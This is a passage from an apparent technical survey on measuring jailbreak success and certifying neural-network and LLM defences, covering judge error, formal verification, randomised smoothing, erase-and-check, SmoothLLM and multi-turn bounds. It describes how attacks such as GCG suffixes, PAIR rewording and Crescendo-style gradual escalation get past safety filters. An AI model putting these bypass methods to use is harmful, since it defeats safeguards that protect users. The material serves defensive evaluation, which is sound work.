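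Many testers, including Hughes and colleagues and Nasr and colleagues, check every reported success by hand. This removes false positives but doesn't find harmful replies that the judge wrongly passed as harmless. People also have to read a random sample of the passed replies to estimate the judge's recall. Biroli did so for a 3-billion-parameter model and found that 3% of the replies passed by both his judges were harmful (95% confidence interval 1% to 9%). If that rate holds for all the passed replies, the judges missed more harmful replies than they caught.

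Biroli's two judges also flagged different shares of the same replies, 4.4% and 0.3%, so the choice of judge changed the reported rate by a factor of about 15. People considered only 14% of the first judge's flags harmful, compared with 79% of the second's.

A judge's false positives can change which attack looks strongest. In one case in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Best-of-N sampling had the highest reported attack success rate but the lowest after correcting for the judge's precision (the share of its flags that are right). Sampling more replies gives a faulty judge more chances to flag a harmless one.

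*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found that repeated sampling was often less affected by false positives than a single attempt. The difference probably depends on how many replies the judge flags for each request. If only one in seven flags is right, a request with one flag has probably not been broken, and an attack that stops at its first flag collects no further evidence. A request with ten flags has about a 79% chance of at least one real success, provided the judge's errors are independent.

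### Reporting a null result

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* recommends that papers publish the judge's precision and recall on a human-labelled sample, correct the ASR for precision, and test whether an attacker can fool the judge. For a null result, the labelled sample should come from the defence under test, because a judge's recall may differ on another model's replies. A reader also needs to know:

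- which version of the defence the tester attacked, and under what threat model;
- how the tester chose the requests and methods, how many attempts each request got, and how many of those were distinct;
- what the attacker knew about the defence, what feedback it received and whether it could learn from failures;
- how much computing power, money and skilled time the attack used, and why it stopped;
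- how often the same attack succeeded with the defence switched off.

Without the last figure, a reader can't tell whether an attack failed because the defence was strong or because the attack was useless. The static attacks, for example, failed even against an undefended GPT-5 Mini.

A tester might report, for example, that an automated attack with no ability to learn tried each of 300 randomly chosen requests once. It succeeded on 120 with the filter off, and the judge flagged no replies as harmful with the filter on. The judge had caught 65% of the harmful replies in a hand-labelled sample, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 1.5% per attempt for this attack on requests of this kind, before allowing for uncertainty in the 65%.

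## How does formal verification prove that a network resists attack?

After an attack fails, an input that the attacker didn't try could still fool the network. Formal verification addresses this by calculating limits on the network's output that hold for every input in a stated region. For an image classifier, the region is usually every picture within $\epsilon$ of an original, and the network is proven robust there if the limits show that the correct label always scores higher than any other.

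A verifier can return one of three answers. "Proved" means that the condition holds throughout the region. "Counterexample" comes with an input in the region that violates the condition. "Undecided" means that the verifier found neither a proof nor a counterexample. A sound verifier never returns "proved" when the condition is false. A complete verifier always returns "proved" or "counterexample" if it has enough time, but it can return "undecided" under a time limit.

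### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network has two inputs and one output:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-1$$

ReLU, the most common building block in verified networks, leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. Suppose a network's output is the correct label's score minus the wrong label's, so the network is right as long as the output is positive. At the original input (1, 0), the output is 1. The attacker may change each coordinate by up to $\epsilon$.

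Interval bounds are the simplest method. At $\epsilon=0.2$, $x_1$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and $x_2$ between −0.2 and 0.2. Both $x_1-x_2$ and $x_1+x_2$ therefore lie between 0.6 and 1.4, and ReLU leaves them unchanged. The output is at least 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, which proves the condition.

At $\epsilon=0.3$, the same calculation gives a lower limit of 0.4 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.2, which proves nothing. But no input produces that output, because the attacker would have to raise $x_2$ to 0.3 to bring $x_1-x_2$ down to 0.4, and lower $x_2$ to −0.3 to bring $x_1+x_2$ down to 0.4. The limit is too low because interval bounds are calculated for each sum separately, even though both contain the same $x_2$.

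Linear bounds keep track of it. Both sums are positive throughout this region, so each ReLU simply passes its input on and the output is

$$(x_1-x_2)+(x_1+x_2)-1=2x_1-1.$$

The $x_2$ terms cancel. Since $x_1$ is at least 0.7, the output is at least 0.4, which proves the condition.

No method can prove that the network resists attack at $\epsilon=0.6$, because the attacker can choose (0.4, 0), where the output is 0.4 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.2.

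| $\epsilon$ | Interval lower bound | Linear lower bound | True minimum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Proved by either method |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Proved by linear bounds only |
| 0.6 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | Counterexample at (0.4, 0) |

The network is robust for every $\epsilon$ below 0.5, but interval bounds can prove this only below 0.25. Between those values, interval bounds would return "undecided" even though the network is robust.

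### Bounds for larger networks

In a larger network, a verifier calculates interval bounds layer by layer. If a layer multiplies its inputs by weights $W$ and adds $b$, and the inputs lie between $l$ and $u$, then its outputs lie between

$$W^+l+W^-u+b \quad\text{and}\quad W^+u+W^-l+b,$$

where $W^+$ contains only the positive weights and $W^-$ only the negative ones. This takes little computation, but each layer adds its own slack to the slack from the layer before.

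Linear bounds are harder to calculate when a ReLU's input $h$ can be either negative or positive. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, call such a neuron unstable and describe unstable neurons as the main source of imprecision. No single line describes what an unstable ReLU does, but two lines can enclose it. If $h$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, then

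$$\lambda h\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(h)\;\le\;\frac{u}{u-l}\,(h-l)$$

for any slope $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. A method called CROWN starts from the output and works backwards, replacing each ReLU with one of these lines, until it has a linear expression in the original inputs. The worst case of a linear expression over a box is easy to find, because each input goes to whichever end of its range does the most harm.

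The slope $\lambda$ affects how tight the bound is. At $\epsilon=0.6$, both neurons in the small network are unstable, with inputs between −0.2 and 2.2. A slope of 1 gives the exact lower bound of −0.2, while a slope of 0 gives a looser bound of −1. Every slope in the range gives a valid bound, so a verifier can search for the best one without risking a false proof. The extension α-CROWN does this by gradient ascent, with a separate slope for each neuron.

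### Branch and bound

If the bounds are still too loose, a complete verifier splits the problem into cases. Suppose the output of the small network must also stay below 2.25 at $\epsilon=0.6$. Its true maximum is 2.2, so the condition holds, but the upper lines give a bound of 2.3, which is too loose to prove it.

The verifier can first split the inputs by the sign of $x_1-x_2$. Where it is negative, the first ReLU is zero and the output is at most 2.2 − 1 = 1.2. Where it isn't, the first ReLU needs no approximation, but the second still does, and the limit stays at 2.3. The verifier therefore splits this case again, by the sign of $x_1+x_2$. Where that is negative, the output is again at most 1.2. Where neither expression is negative, the output is exactly $2x_1-1$, which is at most 2.2. The output is therefore below 2.25 in all three cases, which together cover the whole region.

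Each case comes with a restriction, such as $h\ge 0$, that can make its bound tighter. If $g$ is a linear lower bound on the output, then for any $\beta\ge 0$,

$$\min_{x\in\text{box},\;h(x)\ge 0} g(x)\;\ge\;\min_{x\in\text{box}}\big[\,g(x)-\beta h(x)\,\big].$$

This holds because $\beta h$ is never negative where the restriction is met, so subtracting it never raises the result there. Again, every $\beta$ gives a valid bound, and the verifier can search for a good one. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that this method, called β-CROWN, avoids solving a separate optimisation problem for each case, so a graphics processor can handle thousands of cases at once. The combined program, α,β-CROWN, won the main competition for verifiers every year from 2021 to 2025.

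Other complete verifiers organise the cases differently. Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, extended a standard method for solving systems of linear constraints so that it could handle ReLUs. It split a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary. Tjeng and colleagues gave each unstable ReLU a variable that is either 0 or 1 and passed the whole problem to a general optimiser. NeuralSAT records combinations of active and inactive neurons it has found to be impossible, so it doesn't examine them again.

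Verification has become much faster since Reluplex, which was first tested on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Some of the 186 test problems took days, and a few never finished. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that three programs solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Better algorithms are only part of the reason for the speedup, because hardware also improved in those eight years.

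### Why exact verification can take exponential time

Each split can double the number of cases, so 30 unstable neurons can produce more than a billion cases. Good bounds settle most of them early, but probably no method can avoid exponential growth on every network. The Reluplex paper proved that the problem is NP-complete by showing that ReLU networks can encode logical puzzles.

In the puzzle known as 3-SAT, one has to choose true or false for each variable so that a list of clauses all hold. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$" then becomes

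$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}(c-a-b),$$

which is 0 if $a$ and $b$ are false and $c$ is true, and 1 in every other case. The sum over $m$ clauses reaches $m$ only if they all hold. A second output adds up $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ for every variable $x$. For values between 0 and 1, this is zero only if each variable is exactly 0 or 1, so it rules out answers such as "half true".

A verifier that decides whether any input brings the first output to $m$ and the second to zero also decides whether the puzzle has a solution. If it could always do this in time polynomial in the network's size, it could also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, along with thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast general method.

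Finding a counterexample is NP-complete. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) shows that this remains true for ordinary adversarial attacks on ReLU classifiers, and that proving there is no counterexample is coNP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check once found, but a proof of robustness may have to list exponentially many cases.

The competition includes 100 networks built from such puzzles, with up to 100 variables each. Three verifiers got all 100 right, so the encoding alone doesn't make a problem hard. A fourth, PyRAT, found counterexamples for all 50 solvable puzzles but proved that none exists for only 9 of the 50 unsolvable ones.

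### Attack first, then prove

Finding a counterexample usually takes far less computation than finding a proof, so it makes sense for a verifier to begin with an attack. NNV, developed at Vanderbilt University, first tries a fixed number of sampled inputs. If one violates the condition, no proof exists and the verifier can stop. Otherwise, it calculates loose bounds, then tighter ones, and performs an exact analysis last.

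SobolBox, another competitor, also relies on search for its positive answers. It samples inputs evenly across the region, refines the most extreme outputs it finds, and reports that the condition holds if none of them violates it. Its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound". On safeNLP, a benchmark of small text classifiers, the organisers marked 403 of its answers as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample, almost 40% of those it gave. They found nearly all of these only after allowing for rounding errors of one millionth when checking other programs' counterexamples. Although the classifiers have just 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters, SobolBox's search often missed violations close to the limit.

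### What verifiers could prove in 2025

VNN-COMP is the annual competition for neural-network verifiers. In 2025 the organisers ran seven verifiers on rented cloud machines of equal cost, using 16 benchmarks in the regular track and 9 in an extended track. Each benchmark could take a total of up to six hours, so a single problem usually had a limit of seconds or minutes. The limit was 20 seconds for safeNLP, 100 seconds for the main image benchmarks and up to 480 seconds for traffic signs. Verifiers earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

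α,β-CROWN won. Of the 2,699 problems in the regular track, it proved 1,493 (55%), refuted 1,082 (40%) and left 124 (5%) undecided. These shares flatter the technology, because safeNLP alone supplied 1,080 of the problems. All but one of the undecided problems came from three image benchmarks, which appear in the table with some of the others. The last two rows belong to the extended track.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
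|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CORA (digits and photographs) | 0.6–1.1 million | 22 | 131 | 27 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 problems for VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, but in some of them the attacker could change only one pixel. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet the attacker could change every pixel, and transformers contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU.

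The shares also aren't estimates of how many ordinary pictures a verifier could settle. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks leave out pictures for which basic linear bounds could already prove the network robust, because including them would have made the competition too easy. A random sample would contain more proved cases.

Verifiers can also give wrong results. One benchmark, SoundnessBench, consists of 50 problems that all have a counterexample, some deliberately hidden where the usual attacks are unlikely to find them. α,β-CROWN found all 50, although its own team designed the benchmark. NeuralSAT found 30 and wrongly reported 12 other problems as proved, while CORA found none and wrongly reported 18 as proved. In the previous year's competition, the version of the verifier Marabou that its developers entered was unsound on vision transformers, as Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024)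 report in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. Developers caught these errors because they knew the right answer or because other programs gave different results, but a company that runs one verifier on its own network has neither check.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of the competition, held in Lisbon. It used the same standard file formats, and the organisers again ran every program themselves.

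### More memory and reused proofs

Linear bounds need a lot of memory, and most verifiers keep everything on a single graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of dividing α,β-CROWN's work between two processors. When they split the calculation itself, each processor needed half as much memory for a network with one very wide hidden layer. But in deeper networks, the method had to use interval bounds for some of the inner neurons. The bounds were then off by about 5 units for a four-layer network and by almost 800 for a six-layer one.

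When Vorobyov and Ilyushin split only the storage of the weights, the bounds were identical to those from one processor, and peak memory fell by 34% to 39% for wide networks. But this didn't help with branch and bound, where the weights take up very little of the memory. For a six-layer digit classifier, the weights needed 1.5 megabytes and the adjustable slopes $\lambda$ about 1.5 gigabytes. They conclude that future work should divide the slopes instead. They tested only two processors and aimed to save memory, so it remains unclear how much a larger cluster would speed up a proof.

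A verifier can also save effort by reusing part of one proof in the next. If an attacker may change any two pixels in a 784-pixel image of a digit, the verifier must consider 306,936 pairs. It can store a box of intermediate values from which it has already proved that the label stays correct. If the intermediate values for a new pair fall inside that box, the rest of the proof is already done. Das and colleagues found that the benefit varies widely. If different pairs make different neurons unstable, a box large enough to contain the values for all the pairs is usually too loose to prove anything. Their program, FastCert, estimates in advance whether stored boxes will help, and was on average 1.13 times as fast as the previous method of reusing them.

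### Training a network to be provable

Developers can also make a network easier to verify. Adversarial training with PGD lowers the loss on the worst input that an attack has found, which may be less than the true worst-case loss. Training with interval bounds lowers a limit that the true worst-case loss can't exceed:

$$\text{loss found by PGD}\;\le\;\text{worst-case loss}\;\le\;\text{loss calculated from bounds}$$

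If the right-hand side is low enough for a picture, the bounds already prove that picture robust.

At $\epsilon=0.3$, interval bounds failed on the small network because it added $x_2$ in one place and subtracted it in another. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1)-1$ gives the same outputs throughout that region without using $x_2$, and interval bounds prove it robust, giving the exact minimum output of 0.4. Training on interval bounds favours the second network over the first, although both are equally robust.

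This preference can reduce accuracy, because interval training penalises features that partly cancel even if they do no harm, and a network may need such features to recognise pictures well. Das and colleagues describe two newer methods that try to penalise these features less. SABR calculates bounds only for small, carefully chosen parts of the allowed region, and TAPS combines interval bounds with PGD. The loss that TAPS minimises is not a guaranteed upper limit, but this doesn't invalidate the final proof, because a sound verifier checks the finished network separately.

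CIFAR-10 networks show the trade-off. The small RobustBench network trained for provable bounds labels fewer than half of ordinary pictures correctly, but the gap between its accuracy under attack and its provable accuracy is only 0.4 points at a limit of 8/255. CNN-B-Adv, which was trained adversarially instead, had a gap of 10.5 points even at the much smaller limit of 2/255.

The narrow gap makes the certified network's score more trustworthy, but the model listed under Mądry and colleagues' paper scores about 11 points higher against AutoAttack at the same limit of 8/255. That model's true robust accuracy may well be higher too, but an attack score can't prove it. A developer therefore has to choose between the certified network's lower score, which a new attack could hardly change, and a higher score that might fall.

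### Loose bounds or undiscovered attacks?

Sometimes no attack succeeds on an image, but verification doesn't prove that the network is robust there either. The network may be robust on that image while the bounds are too loose to show it, as happened at $\epsilon=0.3$ in the small network, or there may be a counterexample that no attack has found.

The vision-transformer benchmark gives some idea of whether loose bounds or missed counterexamples are more common. Its designers kept only CIFAR-10 pictures that basic linear bounds couldn't easily prove and that PGD couldn't break at a limit of 1/255, with 100 steps from each of 1,000 random starting points. α,β-CROWN then proved 125 of the 200 pictures and found no counterexamples. Loose bounds were therefore the reason in at least 62.5% of cases. The remaining 75 could have either cause, although any counterexample among them must have escaped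 a very thorough attack.

Improvements in verifiers suggest the same explanation. Better bounds let verifiers prove CNN-A-Adv robust on a larger share of images, but the network had already been robust on all the additional images.

For small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, Marro and Lombardi used an exact solver to find the smallest change that alters a picture's label, then compared it with the smallest change found by a pool of seven ordinary attacks. On average, the attacks overestimated it by 2.04% to 4.65%, depending on the dataset and attack settings. With an error of 4.65%, an attack limited to 8/255 would miss a counterexample only if the nearest one lay between about 7.6/255 and 8/255, and few pictures are likely to fall in that narrow range.

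The comparison was possible only because the networks were small enough for an exact solver, and attacks may do worse on larger networks. The comparison also doesn't apply to defences that mask their gradients, where a wide gap between attack and proof is more suspicious.

### Is defending harder than attacking?

Published defences have failed so regularly that some researchers suspect a mathematical reason. Marro and Lombardi offer one. An attacker has to find one input $x'$ near $x$ that changes the label. A developer has to find weights $\theta$ for which no nearby input changes it:

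$$\text{attack:}\;\;\exists x'\;\; f_\theta(x')\neq f_\theta(x)\qquad\qquad \text{robust training:}\;\;\exists\theta\;\forall x'\;\; f_\theta(x')=f_\theta(x)$$

The developer's problem of finding robust weights is provably among the hardest in a class called $\Sigma_2^P$. Most computer scientists believe that this class is strictly harder than NP, an assumption similar to the better-known one that P differs from NP. If they are right, a developer who could solve any attack problem instantly would still have no fast general method for finding robust weights.

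The proof extends the encoding of logical puzzles by treating some of the variables as weights and the rest as inputs. The developer first sets the weights, trying to ensure that no inputs can make the formula true. The attacker, who knows all the weights, then needs to find only one set of inputs that makes it true.

The developer's problem is this hard even for a single input. Marro's earlier thesis on the same result, *Asymmetries in Adversarial Settings*, describes the full task as keeping the network acceptably accurate and making it robust around every natural input.

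The theorem has three main assumptions:

- Inputs have a fixed size and limited precision, as digital images do.
- The problem may specify which weights count as valid. Without such a restriction it could be trivial, since a network with all its weights set to zero gives every picture the same label and is perfectly robust.
- Difficulty means difficulty in the worst case. The proof uses networks constructed to encode puzzles, regardless of whether training would ever produce anything like them.

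Because of the last assumption, the theorem doesn't show that robust training is hard for photographs, and Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that particular cases may be manageable. For one simple family of classifiers, other researchers have found a fast algorithm that either proves robustness or finds a counterexample. Marro and Lombardi expect the difference to matter in practice because logical puzzles with the same two-stage structure are in fact much harder to solve than ordinary ones. The analogy is reasonable, but the broken defences described earlier mostly failed for more ordinary reasons, such as masked gradients and weak testing.

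The theorem also compares attacking with training, not with verification. Once the weights are fixed, proving robustness around one picture means showing that no attack on it exists, so a single run of a complete verifier either finds an attack or proves there is none. The extra difficulty is in finding weights for which such a proof exists.

A defence that acts when an input arrives can even reverse the asymmetry. Marro and Lombardi's proof of concept, Counter-Attack, runs an exact attack on every input and flags the input if a change of at most $\epsilon$ would alter its label. If an attacker alters a picture by less than $\epsilon$ to get a different label, the original picture is within $\epsilon$ of the altered one and has another label, so Counter-Attack flags the altered picture. To get past it, the attacker has to make a larger change and find a mislabelled input with no differently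 labelled input within $\epsilon$, which is now the $\Sigma_2^P$-hard problem.

This requires the defender to solve an NP-hard problem for every input and to reject genuine pictures that lie close to a boundary between labels. Counter-Attack needs much less computation if it uses an ordinary attack instead of the exact one. It still flags only inputs that have a differently labelled neighbour, but it can miss some of them.

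## What can be proved about defences too large for exact verification?

Exact verification often runs out of time on image networks with a few million parameters, and language models have billions. Developers who want a proof for a larger model usually wrap it in a simpler procedure, such as a vote among its outputs on altered copies of the input, and prove a property of that procedure. Such a proof can be made without analysing the model's internals.

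### Voting over noisy copies of a picture

Randomised smoothing turns any image classifier into a "smoothed" one, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the original classifier on each and returns the most common label. Other researchers had already proposed this as a provable defence, but *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derived the strongest guarantee it can give.

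Suppose that the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the original classifier gives the winning label to a noisy copy with probability at least $p$, where $p$ is above one half. Then no change to the picture with a straight-line size below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the smoothed classifier's label. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on the standard normal curve with a share $p$ of the curve to its left. For $p=0.9$ it is 1.28, so noise with $\sigma=0.5$ gives a radius of 0.64.

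The guarantee holds because an attacker who shifts the picture also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and the winning label can lose only so many votes. Cohen and colleagues proved that it loses the most when the boundary between labels is flat and at right angles to the shift. After a shift of size $d$, the label's share of the vote is therefore at least

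$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, a shift of 0.4 leaves the label with at least 68% of the vote, and a shift of 0.64 could bring it down to 50%. The argument holds for a classifier of any design or size. No one can prove a larger radius without knowing more about the classifier, because for any larger shift there is a classifier with the same $p$ whose label changes.

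A radius of 0.64 is small for a large picture. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to this radius can change a thousand colour values by about 5/255 each, or all 150,528 values of a standard ImageNet picture by about 0.4/255. Researchers usually set a per-pixel limit of 4/255 on ImageNet, which allows an overall change of about 6, nearly ten times as large. A certified accuracy at radius 0.64 is therefore not comparable with an AutoAttack score at 4/255.

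### Confidence and cost

Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the developer estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower limit on $p$ at 99.9% confidence, from which they calculated the radius. If 900 of 1,000 copies get the winning label, the lower limit is about 0.87 and the radius is 0.56, compared with 0.64 if $p$ were known to be 0.9. If 90,000 of 100,000 copies get that label, the radius is 0.63.

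The confidence level means that each picture has at most a 0.1% chance of getting a radius that is too large, whatever the attacker does.

Sampling also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit on $p$ is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8$\sigma$. More noise raises the cap but makes the copies harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy pictures to reduce this problem, but the results on ImageNet still show the trade-off. These figures date from 2019, when smoothing was the only certified defence that worked on full-size ImageNet pictures.

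| Size of change covered | Noise, $\sigma$ | Correct without an attack | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds, so the 500 test pictures needed about 15 hours. Classifying a picture without certifying it took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies.

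The certificate applies to the vote, not the original network. A developer might certify the smoothed classifier and then deploy the original because it needs only one run per picture. That deployment has no guarantee, since the original may have an adversarial example well inside the radius. The theorem also covers the vote over all possible noise, while a deployed classifier counts votes on a limited number of noisy copies and abstains if the result is too close. With 100 copies it abstained on 12% of ImageNet pictures, and with 10,000 on 1%. An attacker who stays just inside the radius can push the vote close to 50% and make the classifier abstain much more often.

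### Erasing tokens from a prompt

Like PGD, Gaussian noise doesn't work on text, because text is discrete. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) uses deletion instead. Its method, erase-and-check, protects a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe.

Suppose an attacker adds five meaningless tokens to the end of a harmful request, and the filter then labels the prompt safe. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to a chosen limit $d$. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. If $d$ is at least five, one of these versions is the original request. So if the filter flags that request on its own, erase-and-check will reject the prompt, whatever the added tokens are and however the attacker found them.

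The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's ordinary detection rate on unaltered harmful requests, and the developer can measure it without running any attack. It was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a small classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained for the purpose. The 100% figure comes from 120 prompts, so the true rate on similar prompts could be as low as about 97.5%.

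The proof matters because, without erasing, a GCG attack that added 12 tokens reduced the DistilBERT filter's detection rate to zero.

Erase-and-check can also cover tokens added elsewhere in the prompt, but the number of versions to check grows quickly. The table gives the approximate number for a 100-token prompt.

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Limit | Versions to check |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 21 |
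| In one block anywhere | 20 | 1,800 |
| Scattered anywhere | 6 | 1.3 billion |

Checking for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt with DistilBERT on the shorter prompts that Kumar and colleagues used. Checking more versions also raises the chance of a false alarm, because the method rejects a prompt if any version is flagged. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, it still accepted 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. Checking a random 30% of the versions caught over 90% of GCG's prompts in much less time, but without a guarantee.

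The certificate covers only the addition of up to $d$ tokens. An attacker who rewords the request, as PAIR does, has written a new prompt, and the certificate doesn't apply unless erasing tokens happens to leave something the filter flags. An attacker can also add more than $d$ tokens.

### SmoothLLM and its assumption about attacks

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to the original form of smoothing. It makes $N$ copies of a prompt, randomly changes a percentage of the characters in each and runs the language model on all of them. A judge decides which replies are harmful. SmoothLLM then takes a majority vote and returns one of the replies in the majority.

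The idea came from observing that changing 10% of the characters in one of GCG's strings of odd characters could bring its success rate below 1%. Robey and colleagues therefore assumed that the added string is "$k$-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if at least $k$ of the string's characters change and succeeds otherwise. Given that assumption, simple counting gives the probability that SmoothLLM blocks the attack.

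Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Vicuna, and found that it doesn't hold. GCG's success rate fell gradually as more characters changed, without reaching zero. For random changes on Llama 2, their fitted curve was

$$\text{ASR}(k)\approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013.$$

They therefore replaced the strict assumption with a weaker one, in which an attack may still succeed with probability up to $\varepsilon$ after $k$ or more changes. On the curve, the success rate first falls below 5% at six changes, so they set $k=6$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$.

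Their example has a prompt of 240 characters, of which the attacker wrote the last 100. SmoothLLM changes 24 characters in each copy, and at least six of these fall in the attacker's part 97.8% of the time. The chance that a given copy gets a safe reply is then at least

$$\alpha = (1-0.05)\times 0.978 \approx 0.93.$$

A tie counts as a vote for safety, so with two copies the attack succeeds only if both replies are harmful. The probability of that is at most $0.07^2$, or about 0.5%. With ten copies, the formula gives a probability above 99.99% that SmoothLLM blocks the attack.

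The counting is sound, but the 5% was measured rather than proved. It is also an average over many attack strings, while the definition requires the limit to hold for each one. Suppose 95% of the strings always fail after six changes and 5% always work. The average would still be 5%, but SmoothLLM would fail against those strings every time, and extra copies wouldn't help.

An attacker also has no reason to keep using strings that break easily. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the random changes, and report that PAIR's attacks need a higher $k$ than GCG's. PAIR's prompts are ordinary sentences, which a language model can usually understand despite a few typing errors. Robey and colleagues found SmoothLLM resistant to adaptive versions of GCG, but that evidence also comes from particular attacks. SmoothLLM's guarantee holds only for attacks that behave like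 those already observed, unlike the radius that Cohen and colleagues derived, which covers every change of the permitted size.

Text defences can be certified without such an assumption, but the certificate is then much weaker. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes its certified bound as still weak. The bound covers a detector of harmful prompts, not the model's replies, and requires a million noisy copies of each prompt. Smoothing can also be used without a certificate. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces random character changes with rewrites that keep the prompt's meaning, and evaluates this defence against three attacks.

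### Hiding tokens at random

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a certificate that requires no assumptions about how attacks behave. The method, certified semantic smoothing, keeps the developer's instructions intact and hides a random part of the user's text from the model. It repeats this many times and takes a majority vote on whether to refuse or comply. Cheng and colleagues also train the model to make this decision from incomplete text.

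They want to prove that the vote stays the same if an attacker replaces up to $R$ tokens of the user's text. Their attacker can also insert and delete tokens, but the proof compares two prompts of equal length, so it covers only replacements.

Suppose the method keeps $k$ of the text's $N$ tokens and the attacker has replaced $r$ of them. The chance that a random selection contains none of the replaced tokens is

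$$\rho=\binom{N-r}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

In those cases the model receives the same input as it would without the attack. In all the others, the attacker might control the result, so each side's share of the vote can shift by up to $1-\rho$. The proof correctly shows that the result is safe if the winner leads by more than $2(1-\rho)$. But the theorem that Cheng and colleagues state, and that their program uses, requires a lead of only $1-2\rho$, which is smaller by 1.

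The difference removes the guarantee at the recommended setting, which keeps 70% of the tokens in each copy. A single replaced token appears in 70% of the copies. If the model complies whenever it sees that token, the attacker wins the vote, even if the vote for refusal was unanimous before the replacement. The proof would require a lead of 1.4, but a lead can't exceed 1.

Cheng and colleagues nevertheless report a certified accuracy of 92.1% for one changed token and 73.5% for five, with an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens or more against two of their three attacks. Those figures don't follow from the proof. Even under the lenient condition, using 100,000 copies could certify at most seven tokens at this setting. Under the correct condition, keeping 30% of the tokens could certify one changed token, and keeping 10% could certify up to six. At 10%, however, the model scored 34.2% on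 MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which is about half its score when 70% of the tokens were kept.

The attack results don't depend on the theorem. In Cheng and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 8B, the defence cut GCG's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2% and AutoDAN's from 72.1% to 1.5%. It may therefore be useful against known attacks.

### Certifying a whole conversation

Attackers can also spread a request over several turns. In Crescendo, for example, the attacker starts with harmless questions and gradually moves towards a harmful one. In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) try to put a lower limit on the probability that a conversation stays safe for a given number of turns.

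The attacker sees the conversation so far before writing each message, but can change only a few characters of a reference message (five in the main experiments). If each turn is safe with probability at least 95% whatever the attacker does, then the probability that all turns are safe is at least $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, for ten turns and about 36% for twenty.

To get a higher limit, Liu, Chong and colleagues group similar points in conversations into clusters. A conversation that stays in a cluster may be safer than one that moves between clusters, so they bound the two kinds of turn separately. In their example, a limit of 90% on every turn gives only 12% for a conversation of twenty turns. If 17 of the turns stay within a cluster and are 98% safe, while three move between clusters and are 70% safe, the limit is

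$$0.98^{17}\times 0.70^{3}\approx 24\%.$$

The table gives some of their results. The last two columns show how often conversations stayed safe in experiments with particular attacks.

| Model and length | "Certified" lower limit | Safe under small edits | Safe under Crescendo-style attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 5 turns | 55% | 88% | 78% |
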